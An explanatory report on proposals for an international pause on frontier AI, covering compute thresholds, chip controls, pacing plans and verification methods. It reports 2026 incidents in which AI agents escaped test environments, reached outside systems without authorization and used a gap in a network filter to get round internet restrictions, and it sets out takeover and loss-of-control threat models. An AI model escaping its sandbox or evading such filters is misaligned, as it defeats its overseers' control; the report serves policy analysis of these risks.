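# An international pause on frontier AI: how it would be implemented and which catastrophic risks it would leave open

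## What is a pause on frontier AI, and which dangers is it meant to prevent?

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to building AI models more capable than today's best, either for a set time or until agreed conditions are met. An international pause would bind every country able to build such models. No such pause is in force, and the governments of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to the magazine Nautilus. Proposals for a pause date back to 2023 and gained ground in 2026, when developers reported that their models were speeding up the development of the next ones, and when AI systems at two companies broke out of the environments built to contain them.

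### Models, training and chips

A pause would act on models like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) released in September 2026. Like other language models, it consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training, rather than programmers, sets these numbers. A computer shows the model a piece of text, measures how far off its prediction was, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. UA.News explains in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that this first stage, pretraining, takes the most time and money and gives a model its basic abilities. Much of the next stage, post-training, is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more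 likely.

Inference means running a model. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, chips use the model's finished weights to compute an answer, and the weights don't change. Training by reinforcement learning (RL) also includes inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded. A model works as an agent when software lets it run code, browse the web and act on the results, step after step.

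Training and inference both run on AI chips, but a single answer needs only a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training does. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley and co-author of a proposal for a ten-year pause, told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The unit for counting such work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the common yardstick, performs about 10^15 of them per second at the precision usual in training. If Astra's chips were H100s, five months (1.3 × 10^7 seconds) at full speed would come to

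100,000 × 10^15 × 1.3 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Large runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of full speed in practice, which gives about 5 × 10^26 operations. This is an illustration based on Fithian's estimate, not OpenAI's own figure. It shows why so many proposals start from computing power. A run of that size occupies a vast data centre for months, and Fithian thinks a developer would struggle to disguise it.

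OpenAI keeps Astra's weights closed. Users send requests to servers that hold the weights, so the company can refuse a request, monitor an account or withdraw the model. It lacks this control over copies of *gpt-oss*, its pair of smaller open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter those weights, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. The larger of the two models is nearly as accurate on standard tests as o4-mini, one of the company's closed models.

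### Pause, pacing and prohibition

In March 2023 an open letter with more than 1,000 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025 a statement from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company,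 that companies in democracies agree limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

The 2023 letter asked for a pause in the ordinary sense, in which developers would stop training models beyond the existing frontier for a minimum period. The 2025 statement's prohibition would instead last until the conditions are met, which might take decades. It covers only superintelligence, so developers could keep training models better than today's that fall short of it. A treaty could combine the two by stopping training at the present frontier until set conditions are met.

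Pacing, by contrast, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei writes; developers take the time they need to align each model (make it behave as they intend) and safeguard it, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the same distinction in August, saying that pacing means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to a number of those who signed the July statement, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later.

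By the end of November, Anthropic had adopted an experimental pacing rule. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. They also proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that their proposal does not specify who would enforce these measures.

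Whether pacing is enough depends on how much developers can reduce the danger through careful work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would forgo great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts that companies can build AI safely, rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects, but he considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate for superintelligence. Someone who shares that view will want a stop, because pacing would only delay the arrival of a system nobody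 can control.

### The companies' own halts in 2026

No company has done what the 2023 letter asked. The closest steps have been partial halts at OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of which was prompted by problems in the companies' own testing and training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. In an 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned RL run on hold. It continued smaller runs to gather evidence on whether its safeguards worked.

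Anthropic's Claude models had also reached outside systems during tests. The company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its in-house ones, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks while it built an automated detector to monitor them. Most RL had resumed by the start of September, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

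OpenAI's September halt went furthest. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was asked to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool, which used a stored copy of the web, returned irrelevant results, and the agent found a gap in the network filter and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). ChatGPT and the public API kept running, as the newspaper 北京商报 noted in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

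OpenAI ended that halt on 1 October and announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the weaknesses they had used.

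In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, six weeks or more, to guard its weights better and do further work on alignment. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls this very substantial in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover part of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Tech Trenches still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

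All this falls well short of a pause. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the August halts as pacing, and nothing like what the campaign group PauseAI means by a pause. Each halt applied to a single company, which also decided when to end it, and rivals did not wait. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's halt. The September halt was broader than a ban on training in one respect, because it also covered the internal use of finished models with tools. OpenAI was worried about what its models might do that week, and for that concern it hardly matters whether a model is being trained or used.

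### The routes to catastrophe

People who favour a pause do not all fear the same thing. A route, in what follows, is a causal path from AI to catastrophe, and seven of them come up again and again:

- Takeover by a future superintelligence: AI systems design their own successors, each generation faster than humans could, until one with aims its makers did not intend can outplan and overpower them. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip from human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, as InfoCom reports.
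- Loss of control over agents already in use: an agent pursuing some ordinary task breaks through its limits, gains computers or credentials outside its owner's reach, and keeps operating there. No superhuman intellect is necessary, only enough skill and too little supervision.
- Cyberattack: a criminal group or a state uses a model to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and disables power, banking or hospitals. The computer scientist Dawn Song, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, writes that frontier agents can already discover and exploit flaws in real software.
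- Biological or chemical attack: a model supplies the expertise that would-be attackers lack, such as how to plan the work or why a step in the laboratory keeps failing, and so lets a small group make a weapon that once took a state programme.
- Concentration of power: a government, company or faction that controls the strongest AI no longer needs the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal to cooperate used to restrain rulers.
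- War between states: a government that expects a rival's AI to bring decisive military superiority attacks before that happens, or automated weapons and advice escalate a crisis faster than leaders can stop it.
- Mass unemployment and gradual loss of human influence: firms and governments hand over work and then decisions to AI because it is cheaper and better, and people lose their incomes and eventually their say, without any single moment of defeat.

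These routes require different technology. A takeover by superintelligence requires a model that nobody has built yet, so a pause would prevent it for as long as the pause held. Someone who uses Astra to help attack a hospital network needs only to run inference on existing weights, which would still be available after a halt to training.

What a pause can prevent also depends on when it starts. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. If the six-month letter had succeeded, frontier models would have remained without those abilities for those months, but a pause that began now would start after models had gained them.

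Some routes to catastrophe combine misbehaviour that today's models already show with capabilities they still lack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

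## What would a pause forbid, and what would it still allow?

Officials can't test a model's abilities before it is trained, so the published designs regulate what goes into making one, which can be checked beforehand. A draft treaty from 2025 would limit how much computation a training run can use, and a proposal from October 2026 would limit the kinds of chip that factories can make. Two other designs, both from November 2026, would pace development rather than pause it, because frontier training would continue. One caps the share of a company's computing that goes into improving its models, and the other makes a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next.

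### A ceiling on training runs

The draft treaty comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states, run by a council on which each of the two holds a veto. A technical body would handle the daily work. The central rules depend on how many FLOP a training run uses:

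- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking or reporting.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and obtain approval.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- A model that already exists when the treaty takes effect may receive further training only in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, with approval again necessary above 10^22.

The draft defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as pretraining. The operations in a run are counted as either the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers could not lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

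A developer who wants to train in the middle band would have to show the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exemption could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

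Inference on existing models would stay legal. OpenAI could keep selling access to Astra and make small adjustments to it, but could not train its successor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the halt comes early enough. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive measures. They wrote this before the breakouts of 2026. A government that took up the draft today would first have to decide whether current models have already passed that point.

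The treaty would also govern chips. Once it took effect, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, but someone with a few dozen might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. A large data centre could stay where it is. Chips would count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, work on a task together over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, well above an ordinary internet connection. Factories could continue to make AI chips, including chips suited to training, as long as the coalition could track each one from the factory to a monitored facility.

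Finally, the draft would ban some research into more capable AI, since better methods could otherwise make up for smaller training runs. This ban is meant to be narrow enough that work on specialised models can continue.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last, potentially for decades, until conditions like these are met: researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and a single, globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. Governments could add further conditions, for instance on unemployment or concentration of power.

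The drafters don't expect states to accept all this at once. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions as political will grows. States could also collect the chips in stages. In the drafters' example, countries would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. That would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

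### The thresholds in terms of hardware

The limit of 16 chips and the limits on FLOP belong together. At 8-bit precision, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. If 16 of them run at half of full speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, they perform

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing each threshold by this rate gives the time the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach it. The last column repeats the calculation for 100,000 H100s.

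| Total FLOP | Rule in the draft treaty | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval required above this | About 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | Limit for further training of existing models | About 10 weeks | Under 20 minutes |
| 10^24 | Limit for new models | About 2 years | Under 3 hours |

The drafters emphasize the first and last rows. A hobbyist with 16 chips can train small models freely, while a cheat would have to run the same chips for two years to reach the threshold at which new models are banned. The middle row is less reassuring. In ten weeks, someone could give a downloaded open-weight model ten times as much further training as the treaty allows without approval, using unmonitored hardware. This would break the treaty, but the limit on cluster size would do little to stop it. Several small clusters could also try to share a larger run, so the draft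 limits a cluster's total memory as well as its speed.

OpenAI trained Astra, a frontier model, at the Stargate facility in Texas, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Its training took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the limit for new models. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to do that much computation, so nobody could build a rival to Astra in a garage with today's methods.

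The last column also suggests that occasional inspections would not be enough. A data centre of Stargate's size could lawfully run existing models all month and still cross the limit for new models in one afternoon, so inspectors would need to know at all times what its chips are doing.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is also well below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues put OpenAI's larger *gpt-oss* model at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The treaty would therefore forbid companies from training some models that anyone can already download. The drafters point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set its limits below the strength of existing fleets and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison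 is imperfect because the AI treaty would leave existing models in service and only stop anyone from building more like them.

### Does FLOP measure danger?

A common objection to all such thresholds is that FLOP measure the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. Two developers can use the same number of operations and produce very different models because one had better data or a better training method. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass on some of a large model's abilities using a fraction of the original FLOP. A modest model trained on dangerous material may also be more dangerous to release than a much bigger one trained without it.

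The count also excludes the computation a model does after training. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved models' performance by letting them compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues mention this as an early sign that abilities may come to depend less on large training runs, which would make their treaty less effective.

They defend FLOP mostly on practical grounds. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training it. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, and an inspector can check the estimate. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists advantages of computing power, including that officials can measure it and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

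How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on what happens to models above it. LawAI (2025), in comments on a Californian policy report, recommends compute thresholds as a first filter, with capability tests as a promising complement, and exemptions and graded duties for developers. American bills have used thresholds in roughly this way. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate this year, would have required large developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives uses the same figure, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. If such a law covers a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, whereas a treaty pausing development would prevent the model from being built.

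MIRI's draft sets its threshold a hundred times lower than those bills do and attaches a much heavier consequence to crossing it. It argues that a threshold that is too low would leave the world without some useful models for a while, whereas one that is too high might let someone build a system that nobody can control, possibly with no chance to correct the error. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce such a system, so the draft errs on the low side.

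They also want a margin for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. A threshold at today's frontier would start without one. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a model equal to Astra would fit under 10^24 FLOP in less than six years, unless the ban on research slowed the trend.

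The draft also allows the limit to change. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The United States or China could therefore block a permanent cut, even if its own laboratories benefited from the higher limit.

The case for a low line assumes that the main danger comes from a future system far more capable than today's. 

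### Stopping the chips instead

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that governments would then phase out the existing training-capable chips as the new ones became plentiful, so that nobody could use them to restart the AI race.

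Such chips are possible because training and inference make different demands on hardware. In training, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips must communicate as one system (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*). During inference, writing out an answer takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that ordinary AI chips use less than 10% of their arithmetic capacity for this work. A manufacturer could therefore remove many of the arithmetic units and still sell a chip that serves customers well.

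A chip that runs models cheaply could still be used to train them. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the paper's authors, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs. The strictest version has the design and weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Companies already make chips for a single model, but frontier models go out of date so fast that few customers want the chips. A pause would remove that drawback.

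The choice between these versions matters for reinforcement learning. A cheater with flexible inference-only chips could use them to produce the model's attempts and adjust the weights on a small number of hidden training-capable chips. Chips with fixed weights would be no help after the first adjustment, because they could not run the altered model.

The hardwired pause has no FLOP threshold. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect. They want to stop training runs that are much larger than Astra's and that they think would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Small-scale training would therefore face less supervision than under MIRI's draft, but inference could face more. Holliday suggests that the new chips might run only approved models, whereas MIRI's draft lets people run any existing model.

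The authors expect the pause to last about ten years, or longer if training efficiency does not improve too quickly. Some training-capable chips might survive under international governance in what Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* calls scientific preserves.

The main disagreement with MIRI is over whether to keep existing AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that abandoned their treaty might build a prohibited system quickly, since it would still have the necessary chips. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, the same country might need a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, so that people can go on using existing models, and rely on monitoring and enforcement. The hardwired pause would preserve that use with less risk of a sudden return to training. Krueger (2026) is confident about the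 approach, writing in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that "We can stop AI, but we need to target the chips." But replacing the world's chips takes time, and until then the hardwired pause would depend on monitoring too.

### Two designs for slower progress

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI progress by limiting how companies use their chips. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts. Under their plan, each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The company would then keep its capabilities research under a cap, which they suggest setting at 15 per cent of its computing.

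In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, 64 per cent of computing goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to serving customers and 4 per cent to research that does not make models more capable. The cap would move most of the computing used for capabilities research to the other uses. Capabilities research here includes training stronger models, experimenting with better methods, preparing data, and any in-house use of AI to help with these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capability, which makes it harder for a company to evade the cap by calling its research safety work. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that many cases are borderline.

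This plan would not ban any training run, however large. A company could train a successor to Astra within its 15 per cent if it was willing to take longer. Because the cap is a share of a company's computing, it also loosens as the company buys chips. A firm that cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent of its computing would be back at its old level once its total computing had grown a little more than fourfold. Larsen and Dean estimate that their plan would gain about a year, and say this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover. They intend it as a bridge to something stricter, and name MIRI's agreement as one candidate.

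The think tank IFP has proposed a more conditional version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and policy would push companies to move resources elsewhere only if that research passed a set threshold. This would be less of a burden if the danger never came, but it relies on someone noticing in time that the research has passed the threshold.

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes American legislation with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). During the wait, a company could still use older models to help train another one.

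The head of Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models could have a larger effect. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and state agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The authorities could stop its training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

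The effect of a pause depends on whether it stops training or release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer testing before release as pacing AI development, because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory while the public waits. An order against training would slow that growth. Such an order might amount to a pause for a developer that could not meet the safety requirement for years, but Amodei does not intend a general halt, and the law he proposes would not bind other countries. Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests and risk reports but doubts that they would have much effect, since the large laboratories already test their models and a company could write its report to satisfy only the letter of the law.

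### The four designs compared

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Hardwired pause | AI Futures Project | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Pause | Pause | Pacing | Pacing |
| What it regulates | Training runs, chip clusters and some research | Production and stock of chips | Companies' use of their computing | Use of new models in AI research; risky training and deployment |
| Where the line lies | 10^24 FLOP for new models; approval from 10^22; monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Chips that can train frontier models | 15 per cent of computing for capabilities research | A wait of 60 to 90 days; a possible block if safeguards lag behind capabilities |
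| What stays legal | Running existing models; small training runs; approved medium-sized ones | Inference on approved models; small-scale training in practice | Training of any size within the cap | Frontier training, unless the authorities block it |
| How long it lasts | Until conditions are met, potentially decades | About ten years, perhaps longer | Until a stricter regime replaces it | As long as the law stands |

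## How could each side check that the other has stopped?

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its model weights or military secrets to provide it. Inspectors could already count the chips at any site they know about, and they could work out what the chips were doing if the owner let them read the code. Most tools for checking a chip's work without reading its code are still prototypes. Inspectors also could not be sure that they knew about every site.

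In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide verification into three tasks: finding existing undeclared chips, tracking new chips from the factory into monitored buildings, and making sure the chips in those buildings do nothing forbidden. They compared eight proposals and found that these concentrate on the monitored buildings. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first, because better methods and better chips keep shrinking the site a cheat would need.

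### Finding the chips that already exist

A pause would begin with each government declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Each side's intelligence services would then look for anything the other had left out.

Sales records would help each side identify who owns most frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. When Epoch catalogued large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite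 images, it located only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for the biggest sites and had no power to demand answers.

Satellites can find a large site by its cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look out of place on a building of some 2,000 square metres. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for finding these smaller sites, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

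Those figures are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

How much this matters depends on the limit inspectors have to enforce. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier for a 16-chip cluster, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^19 FLOP per second. They would pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty in 28 hours, but would need 19 months for a training run as large as Astra's. With 100,000 chips, that run would take about two months. So a search for secret buildings can't enforce MIRI's ceiling, though it would make a secret rival to Astra slower and riskier to build.

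In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for the buildings that house them. Several small sites might share one training run, and a stolen chip is hard to tell from any other computer part. They have more confidence in methods that focus on people. Only hundreds to thousands of experts can help build frontier models or the chips for them, so a government could check whether its rival's experts have disappeared from their usual jobs. Whistleblowers and interviews could also expose a secret project, regardless of how much electricity it uses.

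### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused, the coalition could stop its production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If the tracking works, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the pause begins.

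START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, let inspectors live beside missile plants and count the missiles that left by checking every vehicle large enough to carry one. These checks couldn't show whether another plant was making missiles in secret. Scher and Thiergart propose similar gates for AI data centres, with fences and cameras that both sides can monitor. Because chips are small enough to carry by hand, the cameras would have to cover the racks as well as the exits.

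In time, chips might report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state.

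Even a perfect count would settle less than it did for missiles, because inspectors would still have to know what each chip was doing.

### Watching chips at work

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each method of checking is. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. Their time estimates cover both designing and introducing a method, and assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They have low confidence in most of these ratings.

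| Method | What it needs | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors and chip identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Switching chips off | Control of main and backup power | High | Under 1 year |
| Limiting links between chips | Different network equipment, cameras, inspections | High | Under 1 year |
| Matching power use to a recorded baseline | Sensors and temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
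| Accounting for all computing time | A register of jobs and ways to check it | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Full records and a data centre both sides trust | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Secure processors and enclosures | Medium | 2–5 years |

The simplest method is to station inspectors in the data centre and let them read the code. This requires almost no new technology, but it exposes weights and methods that a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart suggest choosing inspectors from a neutral party, or having them live on site with limited contact with home. The inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the code they are shown is the code running on the chips.

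Limiting the links between chips doesn't require examining any code. It would cut off the constant traffic that a large training run needs, but a finished model could still answer questions, because it needs only a few dozen chips. An operator could divide its data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and outside connections just fast enough for text. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment. The slow connections might not handle image and video services, which move more data. New training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

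The limit suits some pauses better than others. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need more than a century to match Astra's training, but it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so a pause that followed MIRI's draft would need smaller groups or a second check.

Inspectors could also look for signs of training in a datacentre's electricity use. When thousands of chips train one model, they start and finish each step together, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A service that answers many users at random times doesn't produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test on a whole facility's power use. The test is harder because electrical equipment filters out part of the signal before it reaches the meter.

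Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested the idea on a single chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson clamped a sensor to the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a small language model or trained it. Two earlier studies that year had used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training, and the software classified 97 to 98 per cent of cases correctly. Its detection rates fell below half against some disguises that were missing from those examples. Kimpson instead taught software using only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything that differed from them. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second stretches of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually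 within about three seconds.

The weak point is the baseline recording. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors are recording permitted work, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the monitor, as a government would. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

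### Re-running a sample of declared jobs

In a more precise check, similar to a tax audit, the operator declares every job and the inspectors pick a few to examine in full. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop the operator from rewriting the records afterwards. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to load the matching data into a secure facility. The facility would repeat the computation and report only whether the results agree.

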